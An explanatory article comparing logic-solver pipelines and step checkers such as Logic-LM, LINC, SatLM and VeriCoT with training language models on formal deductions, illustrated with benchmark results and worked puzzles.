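# Checking Language-Model Reasoning with Logic Solvers Compared with Training Models to Reason Formally

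## What are the two approaches, and what counts as a more reliable answer?

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by writing a continuation piece by piece. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the largest models of the time solved many more arithmetic and other multi-step problems when the examples in the prompt showed the intermediate steps. They called these steps a chain of thought, a term that now covers any reasoning a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

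Nothing in this process tests whether one sentence follows from the sentences before it. Researchers have tried to address this in two ways. Some translate the problem, or the model's reasoning, into a formal language and give it to an external program that follows fixed rules. Others train the model on formal deductions, or on problems whose answers a program can grade, so that its own chain of thought goes wrong less often.

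### Deduction and the step that does not follow

If every manager has access to the building and Alex is a manager, it follows that Alex has access. Drawing conclusions of this kind is deduction. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true, and an argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* equivalently describes a valid argument as one with no counterexample, meaning no situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have false premises. If the company has locked out half its managers, the argument about Alex is still valid, but the premise that every manager has access is false.

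If the second premise is changed to "Alex is not a manager", concluding that Alex has no access is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same case to illustrate how a language model goes wrong. In its version, Alex is not a manager but has access because Alex is an engineer. The invalid argument reads as smoothly as the valid one, so fluency is poor evidence of validity. Wei and colleagues (2022) saw this most clearly in the smaller models they tested, which wrote "fluent but illogical" chains of thought and did worse with them than without them.

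First-order logic is a formal language for such arguments. It has names for things, predicates for their properties and relations, connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). The valid argument about Alex becomes:

∀x (Manager(x) → Access(x))
Manager(alex)
Therefore: Access(alex)

Two features make the language useful to a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), the language's rules of deduction are sound and complete, meaning they yield a derivation for every valid argument and no invalid one. The language is also unambiguous. The entry's example is the English sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two readings, depending on where the speaker pauses. A formula needs parentheses, so whoever translates the sentence has to choose one reading.

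"Formalization" refers to both that translation and the formal text it produces. A faithful formalization means the same as the original text, including any errors in it. Translating the first premise as "all and only managers have access" is unfaithful because it changes the premise's meaning, which makes the invalid argument about Alex valid.

### What goes in and what comes out

A solver is a program that derives or searches for answers by fixed logical rules. Microsoft's Z3 takes in a set of constraints. Bjørner and de Moura write in *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover* that it can check whether a solution exists and, if so, provide it. In *Introduction to SMT with Z3*, Hadzic (2019) gives a small example about getting dressed. The constraints are "a tie or a shirt," "no tie or a shirt," and "a tie or no shirt." Only wearing both satisfies all three, so Z3 returns that solution.

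A constraint solver can test entailment too, by a detour through contradiction. The user adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and asks whether everything on the list can be true together:

p₁, …, pₙ entail c exactly when p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ ∧ ¬c has no solution.

For the valid argument, the list is "every manager has access", "Alex is a manager" and "Alex has no access". No situation satisfies all three statements, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the entailment holds. For the fallacy, the list is "every manager has access", "Alex is not a manager" and "Alex has access". The solver finds a situation that satisfies all three, which is the counterexample. If neither a statement nor its negation follows from the premises, the right verdict is "unknown", which many logic tests offer as a third answer alongside true and false.

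Theorem provers search for a derivation. Prover9 (2009) takes assumptions and a goal in first-order logic and prints a proof if it finds one. A prover that finds no proof may search forever, because no program can detect every case in which a first-order conclusion does not follow. Prover9 therefore comes with a companion program, Mace4, which looks for counterexamples. In practice, users set a time limit, and some questions are still unanswered when it expires.

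An interpreter runs a program and returns its output. In one word problem from Wei and colleagues' paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered without a chain of thought gave 27. An interpreter that receives 23 − 20 + 6 will return 9 every time. If it received 23 + 20 + 6 instead, it would return 49, because it has no access to the word problem and can't detect that the expression is wrong.

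A proof assistant takes the proof itself as well as the statement, and either accepts the proof or returns an error message. Lean, the best known in this field, has routines that fill in small steps automatically. Whatever they find is turned into an explicit proof, which a small trusted kernel then checks, according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A bug in a search routine can waste time, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false proof.

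### Three places to put the solver

Discussions of "adding logic" to language models often run together three designs that work differently and fail differently.

In a solver pipeline, the model translates the problem into formal logic or code, and a solver or interpreter works out the answer. Logic-LM and LINC use logic solvers, while Program of Thoughts uses Python. The model may never write an argument. Chen (2025) states in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* that the solver's output must be true if the premises and the code are accurate. Errors can therefore come only from the translation or from any facts the model supplies itself.

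In step checking, the model writes its chain of thought, a translator formalizes the steps, and a solver or proof assistant tests each one. Strictly speaking, this is the only post-hoc design of the three, because a pipeline has no earlier answer to check. Checking improves answers only if the system acts on a rejection by trying again, picking another attempt or declining to answer.

The last design trains the model to answer without a solver. This makes answers better on average but does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. A solver may still be important during training. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe systems that fine-tune a model to imitate the recorded deductions of a logic solver. A solver can also grade the model's work. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic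 Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, give the full reward only when the answer is right and a prover has verified every step. A verifiable reward is any training signal that a program computes by checking an answer, with no human or learned judge. According to *VeriLogic* (2026), the pipelines differ because they call a solver at the time of use but usually do not train the model on verified feedback about its own reasoning.

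Some systems combine the two approaches. *SAT-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to plan and refine its calls to a solver, so the trained model still relies on the solver.

### What "more reliable" can mean

A system can become more reliable in one sense and less reliable in another. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it gets right. Coverage is the share on which it commits to an answer, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. Accuracy therefore equals coverage times precision.

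As an invented example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A checker then withholds every answer whose reasoning steps it cannot verify. It passes 66 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Model with a checker that abstains | 66 | 4 | 30 | 66% | 70% | 94% |

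The checker removed 16 of the model's 20 wrong answers but also rejected 14 of its 80 right ones, perhaps because a translation failed, the prover ran out of time, or the model had reached the right answer by a bad argument. Whether the checker is worth using depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −c, the model alone scores 80 − 20c and the checked system scores 66 − 4c. The checked system scores higher when c exceeds 0.875. The checker would be a nuisance in a quiz but is clearly worth having when the answer is a drug dose. A system could also give the model's own answer whenever the check fails. The user would then get all 80 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, but would know which 70 passed the check.

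In Chen's experiments, the second version of a solver pipeline had higher accuracy than the first but apparently lower precision, the share of answered questions it got right. The test was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for general knowledge. Llama 2, a small model from 2023, got 60.6% right by chain of thought. A solver pipeline with the same model got 48.5% right and left 17.8% of questions unanswered, mostly because the solver could not run the code. The second version, which blocked any output that would break the solver's grammar, cut the unanswered share to 1.5% and raised accuracy to 54.5%. If those accuracies count an unanswered question as wrong, precision fell from about 59% to about 55%, because much of the newly runnable code gave wrong answers. The second version also used a different model for the translation, so the grammar may not be the whole cause. The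 accuracy gap between the two designs is specific to that generation of models. In 2026, with the newer Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found accuracy close to the maximum on ProverQA, a set of machine-generated first-order problems. An agent that called solvers scored only slightly above their trained model and used far more text.

Robustness is how well these figures hold up as problems grow. Measuring it requires problems whose size can be adjusted, such as knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each islander always lies or always tells the truth and the task is to work out who is who. Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on puzzles with three to seven islanders, rewarding only the format and the final answer, and tested it on puzzles with two to eight. The share of right answers fell from 99.6% with two islanders to 94.3% with eight. The share of puzzles with both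 a right answer and valid reasoning fell from 64.8% to 47.9%.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues for reporting that second figure because a score based on final answers cannot separate a system that builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts, and because one bad step by a tool-using agent can do damage even if the answer is fine. Accuracy and the second figure can differ widely. On the hard part of ProverQA, the same answer-only training raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' model from 46.0% to 91.3%, but only 22.0% of the trained model's responses combined a right answer with reasoning judged valid. With a prover grading the steps, accuracy was about the same, at 93.0%, and the combined figure was 76.1%.

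Another language model assigned these validity scores, because expert review at that scale was not feasible. The judge may be more likely to approve neatly labelled steps than free prose, which would inflate the prover-trained model's score. Even so, layout alone is unlikely to explain a 54-point difference.

How often a right answer comes from bad reasoning depends a good deal on the kind of question. Wei and colleagues read 50 right answers to arithmetic word problems in 2022 and found that only two had been reached by coincidence. A number such as 1,392 is hard to reach by accident. A guess succeeds about half the time on the version of ProverQA used by Chen and colleagues, who removed the "uncertain" items and left only true and false. It also depends on how the model is trained. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B trained without step checks got 90.3% of the hard ProverQA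 problems right, with a formal verification rate (a measure of how valid the individual steps are) of 82.5%. Training with step checks raised the two figures to 92.6% and 93.6%.

Validity in this sense is a property of the written text. Chen points out that a model may not have reached its conclusion from its stated premises at all, and no logic solver can determine whether it did.

### The recurring test sets

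Six collections of problems recur in this literature. In three of them, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a set of premises. ProofWriter contains machine-generated English facts and rules, with reference proofs that show which facts and rules a deduction needs. PrOntoQA is also synthetic. It uses chains of made-up categories ("every wumpus is a tumpus") so that world knowledge doesn't help and a program can recover the structure of the model's proof. FOLIO has more natural and varied English, written by people and paired with first-order formulas, but no reference proofs.

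The other three are constraint puzzles. AR-LSAT takes its multiple-choice questions from the analytical reasoning part of the American law school admission test, where a typical task is to schedule speakers or assign seats under a list of conditions. The task in LogicalDeduction is to order a handful of objects, such as books on a shelf, from clues about their relative positions. ZebraLogic generates "who owns the zebra?" logic-grid puzzles and can increase the number of houses and attributes step by step, which makes it well suited to finding the puzzle size at which a method starts to fail.

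## How does a model hand a problem to a logic solver or an interpreter?

The early solver pipelines needed no additional model training. Their developers wrote a prompt with a few worked examples, each pairing a problem in English with its code or formulas, and added the new problem at the end. The model followed the pattern and wrote code or formulas for the new problem. A script then extracted them from the reply, ran them in the solver or interpreter, and read the result.

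The designs differ in how much work the model does before handing the problem to a solver or interpreter. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three jobs: parsing (turning the text into a formal description), planning (deciding which steps lead to the answer) and execution (carrying out the steps). In a chain of thought, the model does all three.

### Programs that do the arithmetic

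Execution was the first job that researchers took away from the model. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had the model write its reasoning as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran. In this style, the problem about the cafeteria's apples becomes:

```
apples_at_start = 23
apples_used = 20
apples_bought = 6
answer = apples_at_start - apples_used + apples_bought
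```

The model writes the last line but leaves the sum to the interpreter.

The advantage grows with the length of the calculation. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty additions in a row right. A Python loop of a few lines does all fifty correctly. A program can also call a library. In one of the paper's examples, a question about an interest rate leads to a cubic equation, which the program passes to SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

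The program still works as a chain of thought, but written in a programming language. Chen and colleagues measured 71.6% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy fell to 60.2% when they replaced the descriptive variable names with a, b and c, and to 45.8% when the model had to write one final equation with no intermediate steps.

They tested the method on five sets of mathematical word problems (GSM8K, AQuA, SVAMP, TabMWP and MultiArith) and three sets of questions about financial reports (FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA). The paper reports an average gain of around 12 percentage points over chain of thought. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, average accuracy over seven of the sets rose from 56.7% to 68.9%. Accuracy rose most on the financial questions, because they involve numbers in the millions. On FinQA, it rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. GPT-4 improved less on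 easy problems, rising from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K, but it still gained 16 points on FinQA.

A simpler fix is to keep the chain of thought and correct its arithmetic with a calculator. That raised Codex's score on GSM8K only from 63.1% to 65.4%. The paper attributes the small gain to the calculator step, which was too rigid to catch many miscalculations. The result therefore does not prove that programs improve anything beyond arithmetic.

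Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, proposed almost the same method at the same time and scored almost the same on GSM8K (72.0%). They also isolated the effect of arithmetic more cleanly, by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with chain of thought, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs. They then compared 25 pairs of chains of thought, one for the original problem and one for the large-number version. In 16 pairs the steps were nearly identical, so in most cases the model had planned the solution as before and then got the arithmetic wrong.

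In the example at the front of the PAL paper, the chain of thought does the arithmetic correctly but sets up the problem wrong. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a grocery store. The chain of thought computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, subtracting the returned loaves when it should have added them to get 74. An interpreter given the same expression would also return 62.

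Errors of this sort are what remains once a machine does the sums. Chen and colleagues read 198 wrong answers that Program of Thoughts gave to numerical questions in TAT-QA. In 47% of them the model had put the wrong value into a variable, in 33% it had written the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had done both. (They judged the last 5% to be right after all.)

Running model-written code is also risky because the code might delete files. The team let the programs import only a fixed set of modules. They found this workable for mathematics but thought it might be too restrictive for other tasks.

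### Describing a problem instead of solving it

A program like the one above is imperative, meaning that it lists operations in the order in which to perform them. Somebody has to work out that order. One example in SatLM's prompt concerns Jason, who had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and now has 12. To write a program, the model has to turn the story round and compute 20 − 12. A declarative translation simply records what the story says, with the unknown left in place:

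```
12 = 20 - given
solve(given)
```

The difference is trivial here, but it matters when a problem has several unknowns that depend on one another, or when the text lists conditions without hinting where to start. Ye and colleagues therefore showed the model examples that contained only facts, constraints and a question. The model parsed the problem, and Z3 planned and executed the solution. Some prompts also included the English sentences that the formulas translated, written as comments, which the team found made the translations more accurate.

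With Codex, SatLM helped most where planning was hard. On 547 grade-school math problems chosen because their human-written solutions appeared to use systems of equations, it solved 69.4%, compared with 43.4% for Python programs and 46.5% for chain of thought. On grade-school problems in general, it solved 71.8% and Python programs solved 72.7%, since the text usually presents the steps in a workable order. On questions from the law school admission test, SatLM scored 35.0%, which is low but better than chain of thought's 23.5%. The researchers left Python out of that comparison because it has no built-in way to draw logical inferences.

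The gap on systems of equations may make Python look weaker than it is, because the programs in the comparison did no symbolic algebra. A Python program can do symbolic algebra by calling SymPy, as some programs in Program of Thoughts did.

To find out where the gain came from, the team kept the declarative translation and removed Z3. On the systems of equations, the results with the same model were:

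| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 46.5% |
| Write the constraints, then answer at once | 26.6% |
| Write the constraints, then solve them by chain of thought | 54.5% |
| Write the constraints, then let Z3 solve them | 69.4% |

Setting the problem out first helped somewhat even without a solver, if the model then reasoned about what it had written. The solver added another 15 points. In a sample of problems that Z3 solved and the model alone did not, 72.5% of the model's errors were planning errors that a calculator would not have fixed, such as dropping a term while expanding an equation.

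A constraint solver can also fail in more informative ways than an interpreter, which either returns a value or stops with an error. Z3 can report that the constraints contradict each other, and a further search can show that they allow more than one answer. Either result usually means that the translation is wrong. In one problem, a dog is 30 inches long, with a tail half the length of its body and a head one sixth the length of its body. Codex translated this as if the dog had only a head and a tail, with the tail half of the dog's total length and the head a sixth. These lengths, 15 and 5 inches, do not add up to 30, so the constraints have no solution. In another problem, three numbers add up to 500, but the model left the 500 out of its constraints, so many answers satisfied them.

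SatLM returned no answer in such cases. On the systems of equations, it answered 90.0% of the questions and got 77.1% of those right, while the Python programs answered 95.8% and got 45.2% of those right.

Many bad translations give no such signal. In one word problem, Martin rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big one, and rings the two 52 times in all. The intended meaning is a third as often plus four, which makes 36 rings of the big bell. Codex multiplied by four instead of adding four. Its equations have exactly one solution, about 22.3 rings, so the solver returned an answer without reporting an error.

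### Three people and three seats

A small puzzle shows the whole process. Ana, Ben and Cem sit in a row of three seats, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Ana sits somewhere to the left of Ben. Cem is not in seat 1. Must Ana sit in seat 1?

A faithful formalization looks like this:

```
ana, ben, cem ∈ {1, 2, 3}
ana ≠ ben,  ana ≠ cem,  ben ≠ cem
ana < ben        (Ana is to the left of Ben)
cem ≠ 1          (Cem is not in seat 1)
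```

The model has to add the second line because the puzzle only implies that two people do not share a seat. Without that line, Ana and Cem could both be in seat 2, with Ben in seat 3, and the answer would change.

Because the question asks what must be so, the pipeline tests entailment by looking for a counterexample. It adds "Ana is not in seat 1" to the list:

```
ana ≠ 1
```

Now neither Ana nor Cem can have seat 1, so Ben must have it. But Ana must sit to the left of Ben, and no seat is to the left of seat 1, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". No arrangement fits the puzzle unless Ana has seat 1, so the answer is yes.

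Suppose now that the model makes one mistake and translates "left of" the wrong way round, as ana > ben. The six possible orders show what happens:

| Seats 1, 2, 3 | Cem not in seat 1? | Fits with ana < ben | Fits with ana > ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cem | yes | yes | no |
| Ana, Cem, Ben | yes | yes | no |
| Ben, Ana, Cem | yes | no | yes |
| Ben, Cem, Ana | yes | no | yes |
| Cem, Ana, Ben | no | no | no |
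| Cem, Ben, Ana | no | no | no |

With the reversed constraint, the solver looks for an arrangement in which Ana is not in seat 1 and finds Ben, Ana, Cem, so the pipeline answers no. If it also tests the opposite claim, it reports that Ana can never be in seat 1, although the puzzle requires her to be there. The formulas are grammatical and consistent and the solver has made no error, so running it again would produce the same answer.

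Leaving out a condition causes a different kind of error. If the model omits the condition that Cem is not in seat 1, the order Cem, Ana, Ben also becomes possible. Ana is then in seat 1 in some arrangements and seat 2 in another, so the solver can prove neither that she must be in seat 1 nor that she cannot be. A pipeline with three possible answers then returns "unknown". That is also wrong, but a user is less likely to act on it.

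People make this kind of mistake too. SatLM's prompt for the law school questions includes the researchers' handwritten translation of a question about which treatments a doctor will prescribe. Option A names treatments F and M, but the formula next to it tests treatments U and V. Option A is wrong on either reading, so the mistake does not affect the answer.

### Logic-LM: four languages and a fallback

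In *LOGIC-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built a pipeline for several kinds of logic problem. A language model, prompted to act as the formulator, translates the problem and the question. A solver works on the translation, and an interpreter turns the solver's output into an answer. For example, the interpreter may match "entailment" to "true", or turn a list in which the convertible has position 1 into the statement that the convertible is the oldest car.

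No single formal language suited every test set, so the team used four:

| Formal language | Example | Solver | Test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming: facts and if–then rules | If a circuit is complete and has a bulb, the bulb glows | Pyke | PrOntoQA, ProofWriter |
| First-order logic | A Czech person wrote a book in 1946 | Prover9 | FOLIO |
| Constraint satisfaction: variables, their possible values, and constraints | blue_book > yellow_book | python-constraint | LogicalDeduction |
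| Satisfiability formulas, in SatLM's grammar | Xena and exactly three others repair radios | Z3 | AR-LSAT |

Pyke applies the rules to the known facts to derive new facts, or works backwards from the question to the facts that would settle it. Prover9 rewrites the formulas in a standard form and searches for a derivation. The python-constraint package lists every arrangement that satisfies the constraints. For AR-LSAT, the pipeline uses Z3 to check each answer option separately. To find which intern cannot go to Tuscany, it adds "Farber goes to Tuscany" to the constraints and checks whether a solution remains, then does the same for the other four options. The developers matched languages to test sets in advance, so the experiments do not show whether a model could pick the right language for a problem of unknown type.

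Some translations do not run at all, because of a misplaced bracket or a variable that no quantifier covers. Logic-LM then falls back on chain of thought and uses that answer. (An optional self-refinement step, which the main results leave out, first sends the error message back to the model for another try.) The fallback means that the published accuracy belongs to a mixture of two methods, and the executable rate, the share of translations that the solver could run, shows how much each contributed. With GPT-4, the results were:

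| Test set | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

On AR-LSAT, only a third of GPT-4's translations ran, and 60.0% of those led to the right answer. Chain of thought supplied the answers to the other questions. The total score was 43.0%, so about 35% of the chain-of-thought answers must have been right, which is the method's usual score on this test. All of the improvement therefore came from the third of the questions that reached Z3. It is less clear how much of it was due to the solver, because the questions that GPT-4 could translate may also have been the easier ones.

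PrOntoQA is the exception. Every translation ran, so Logic-LM never used the fallback, yet about one answer in six was wrong. Because the solver follows fixed rules, the errors almost certainly came from translations that ran but did not match the text, or from the handling of the output. Chain of thought was nearly perfect on the same questions. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because PrOntoQA only requires applying one rule after another to the known facts, as a chain of thought already does. The solver helped more with first-order logic problems and constraint puzzles, which often require trying out assumptions and ruling out cases. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought also grew with proof length, from 7.1% on questions that needed no deduction to 39.4% on those that needed the most.

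The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 18.4% over chain of thought, is a relative gain. On AR-LSAT, for instance, a rise from 35.1% to 43.0% is about 8 percentage points but a relative gain of 23%. The 18.4% figure averages fifteen such relative gains, from three models (two versions of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4) on five test sets. The average gain is about 7 percentage points, or about 5 for GPT-4 alone. Low starting scores inflate the relative figure. One of the older models rose from 17.3% to 26.4% on AR-LSAT, a relative gain of more than 50%, on a test where guessing among the five options would score 20%.

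GPT-4 made the mistake from the seating puzzle in an actual LogicalDeduction problem about five golfers. Dan comes second, Dan finishes above Eve, Eve above Amy, and Amy above Eli. The only possible order is Rob, Dan, Eve, Amy, Eli, so Eve is third. GPT-4 numbered the places from 1 for first, but wrote "Dan finished above Eve" as Dan > Eve, which puts Dan behind her. The system then chose a wrong option. The faulty constraints allow three different orders, two with Amy third and one with Rob third, so no option was certain. Logic-LM's interpreter only checks whether an option appears among the solver's arrangements. Requiring the option to hold in all of them would have exposed the problem here, but not in the seating puzzle, where the reversed constraint gives a definite wrong answer.

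### LINC: ten translations and a vote

A model that samples its output can translate the same text differently each time. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, made use of this. Their pipeline works in three steps:

1. The model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic ten times, with enough randomness in its output for the versions to differ.
2. Prover9 processes each version and returns "true", "false" or "uncertain", or an error if the formulas are malformed.
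3. The most common result becomes the answer. In a tie, the result that came up first wins.

Voting protects against occasional errors. If three of the ten translations have a misplaced bracket, the other seven can still decide the answer. Voting does not help when the model misreads a sentence the same way most of the time. More votes improved LINC's accuracy on FOLIO, especially with the weaker models, whose formulas were more often malformed. Voting did not improve chain of thought on the same questions.

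The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters. The eight examples in the prompt all came from FOLIO, whose problems have about five premises each. ProofWriter problems have nearly nineteen, so they also tested whether the method could handle much longer lists of premises than those in the prompt. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 with LINC scored 98.3%, about 26 points more than with chain of thought, and GPT-3.5 with LINC scored 96.4%. StarCoder+ with a prover beat GPT-4 without one by 10 points. Chain of thought became less accurate as the proofs grew longer, while LINC's accuracy with the two GPT models stayed close to the maximum. A longer proof doesn't make each sentence harder to translate, and the prover can ignore premises it doesn't need.

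The results were different on FOLIO, which uses more natural English. The team first removed 22 of its 204 questions because they contained errors, such as formulas that contradicted the official answer. On the remaining 182, LINC scored well above chain of thought with StarCoder+ (56.0% against 41.8%) and somewhat above it with GPT-3.5 (62.6% against 54.9%). With GPT-4, LINC scored slightly lower than chain of thought (72.5% against 75.3%), but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

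Logic-LM, also tested with GPT-4 on FOLIO, beat chain of thought by 8 points, which is only 17 questions. The two papers used different prompts and slightly different sets of questions, and Logic-LM could fall back on chain of thought when a translation failed to run. Together, the papers don't settle whether a prover helped GPT-4 at all on this kind of text, though both found a clear benefit on ProofWriter. These results are for models from 2023. By 2026 the benefit had shrunk, at least on ProverQA, where Zhang and colleagues' trained model nearly matched an agent that called solvers.

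To check whether the prover was responsible for the gains, Olausson and colleagues ran a version without it. The model wrote the same kind of formulas and then gave the verdict itself, which did not improve on asking for the answer directly on either test set. With StarCoder+ on FOLIO, neither approach beat always answering "uncertain". In SatLM's experiment, writing constraints helped even without Z3, but only when the model went on to reason step by step from them. When it had to answer at once, as in the LINC test, it did little better than with no constraints. Formal notation does not seem to improve a model's deductions unless a solver or step-by-step reasoning then carries them out.

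### How the errors differ

On FOLIO, GPT-4 was about as accurate with LINC as with chain of thought, but it made different errors. LINC's "true" and "false" answers were correct 93% of the time (precision), compared with 81% for chain of thought. But LINC correctly answered only 60% of the questions whose answer was "true" or "false" (recall), compared with 75%. It also answered "uncertain" more often, on 57% of all questions compared with 41%.

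As the seating puzzle shows, a translation that loses a condition tends to produce "uncertain", while one that adds or reverses a condition can produce a firm wrong answer. GPT-4's translations often left something out but seldom introduced anything false, which is the better kind of error for someone who needs to rely on a definite verdict. But "uncertain" is supposed to mean that neither the statement nor its negation follows, and LINC often returned it only because a fact had gone missing.

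Many of the missing facts were too obvious for the text to mention. One FOLIO problem has the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. Does Harry gain knowledge? GPT-4 produced, in effect:

```
∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Reads(x, y) ∧ Book(y) → Gains(x, knowledge))
Reads(harry, walden)
Goal: Gains(harry, knowledge)
```

Prover9 correctly returned "uncertain". The rule applies to persons who read books, but the formulas don't include the facts that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book, although the second fact is in the text. Adding Person(harry) and Book(walden) completes the proof in one step. Human readers fill in such facts automatically, and so do models that reason in ordinary language, which is probably one reason chain of thought was competitive on this test set.

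Other translations lost information because the models chose symbols poorly. GPT-4 turned the description of Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician into a single predicate, roughly NaziGermanPolitician. A prover treats this as one label, so it cannot derive that Schmidt was German. GPT-3.5 used the predicate FourSides for "all squares have four sides" but FourSided for "all four-sided things are shapes". The prover treats these as unrelated, so it could not conclude that squares are shapes.

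The third problem was malformed formulas, which made up 38% of StarCoder+'s translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. Most often the model had used one symbol in two incompatible roles, such as Summer as a property in one formula and as the name of a thing in another. StarCoder+ also garbled some formulas, translating "The cow eats the dog" as Cow(Eats(Dog)). GPT-4 rarely produced translations that ran but changed the meaning.

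Chain of thought's errors were in the deduction, and a prover makes none of them. Sometimes the model found no evidence for a statement and answered "false" when it should have answered "uncertain". Sometimes it applied a rule backwards. In one problem, the premises said that international students on an F1 visa must apply for a certain permit before they can work, and that Mike must apply for it. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, although the premises don't rule out that other students need the permit too. The model also often failed to find indirect proofs, such as those that assume the conclusion and derive a contradiction.

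As a result, the two methods mostly failed on different questions. Of the 182, LINC alone got 29 wrong, chain of thought alone got 24 wrong, and both got 21 wrong. A system that always picked the better of the two answers would have scored 88%, well above either method, but the experiment didn't provide a way to pick. The team examined the 21 shared failures and found that 16 of the questions were ambiguous or incorrect.

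## How can a solver check reasoning the model has already written?

Step checking starts from a finished chain of thought, unlike the Logic-LM and LINC pipelines, and tests whether each step follows from the source text and the steps before it. The main obstacle is that obvious facts are left unstated, so a strict checker would reject almost every step. The same problem stopped LINC from proving that Harry gains knowledge by reading *Walden*. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, dealt with this by having a language model search for the missing premises and list them for inspection.

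### One step at a time

VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at the start. It takes each step of the chain through four stages:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula F. It reuses the symbols from earlier steps where possible, which guards against mismatches like LINC's FourSides and FourSided. If it cannot produce a usable formula after several attempts, VeriCoT records the step as untranslatable.
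2. Z3 tests whether F contradicts the list. If so, VeriCoT records a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the list entails F. If so, the step passes.
4. If F neither contradicts the list nor follows from it, the language model looks for supporting premises in the question, the source document or common knowledge. VeriCoT translates these, discards any that contradict the list, and repeats the entailment test. If F still does not follow, the step is ungrounded.

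A chain counts as valid only if every step passes.

Suppose the source text reads: "Every manager has access to the building. Alex is a manager. Anyone with both access and a parking permit may use the garage." A model has to decide whether Alex may use the garage, and it writes:

1. Alex is a manager, so Alex has access to the building.
2. Alex has a parking permit.
3. Therefore, Alex may use the garage.

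The formulas are Manager(alex) ∧ Access(alex), then Permit(alex), then Garage(alex). The procedure gives:

| Step | Contradicts the list? | Follows from the list? | Premises found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No, the list is empty | Alex is a manager; every manager has access | Passes |
| 2 | No | No | None | Ungrounded |
| 3 | No | No | Anyone with access and a permit may use the garage | Passes |

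At step 2, Z3 finds one situation in which Alex has a permit and another in which Alex does not, and neither the text nor common knowledge establishes which is true. Step 3 passes because, in the published algorithm, VeriCoT records the error but still adds the ungrounded step to the list. The chain as a whole fails, but the recorded error identifies step 2 as the one that needs attention.

The search for premises is also the weak point, because a language model might offer "managers have parking permits" as common knowledge. That premise is consistent with the list and entails step 2, so Z3 would accept it. VeriCoT can therefore use another language model to judge each premise. This judge accepted 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises, depending on the test set, and the ones it rejected could have let bad steps through.

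Feng and colleagues confuse two of the verdicts even in their own example. Charlie was born in 2005, and the premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, so Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. They write that the claim "Charlie is at most 15" in 2023 would contradict the premise. But an age of 10 satisfies both, so Z3 would find no contradiction, and the claim would be ungrounded.

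### What a "valid" verdict was worth

The team ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 400 ProofWriter questions, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, which come with research abstracts, and 367 questions about US tax law from SARA. Overall accuracy was 75.8%, 81.4% and 80.0%, respectively. The last column below follows from these accuracies and the other figures in the table.

| Test set | Chains validated | Right answers among validated chains | Right answers among the rest |
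|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

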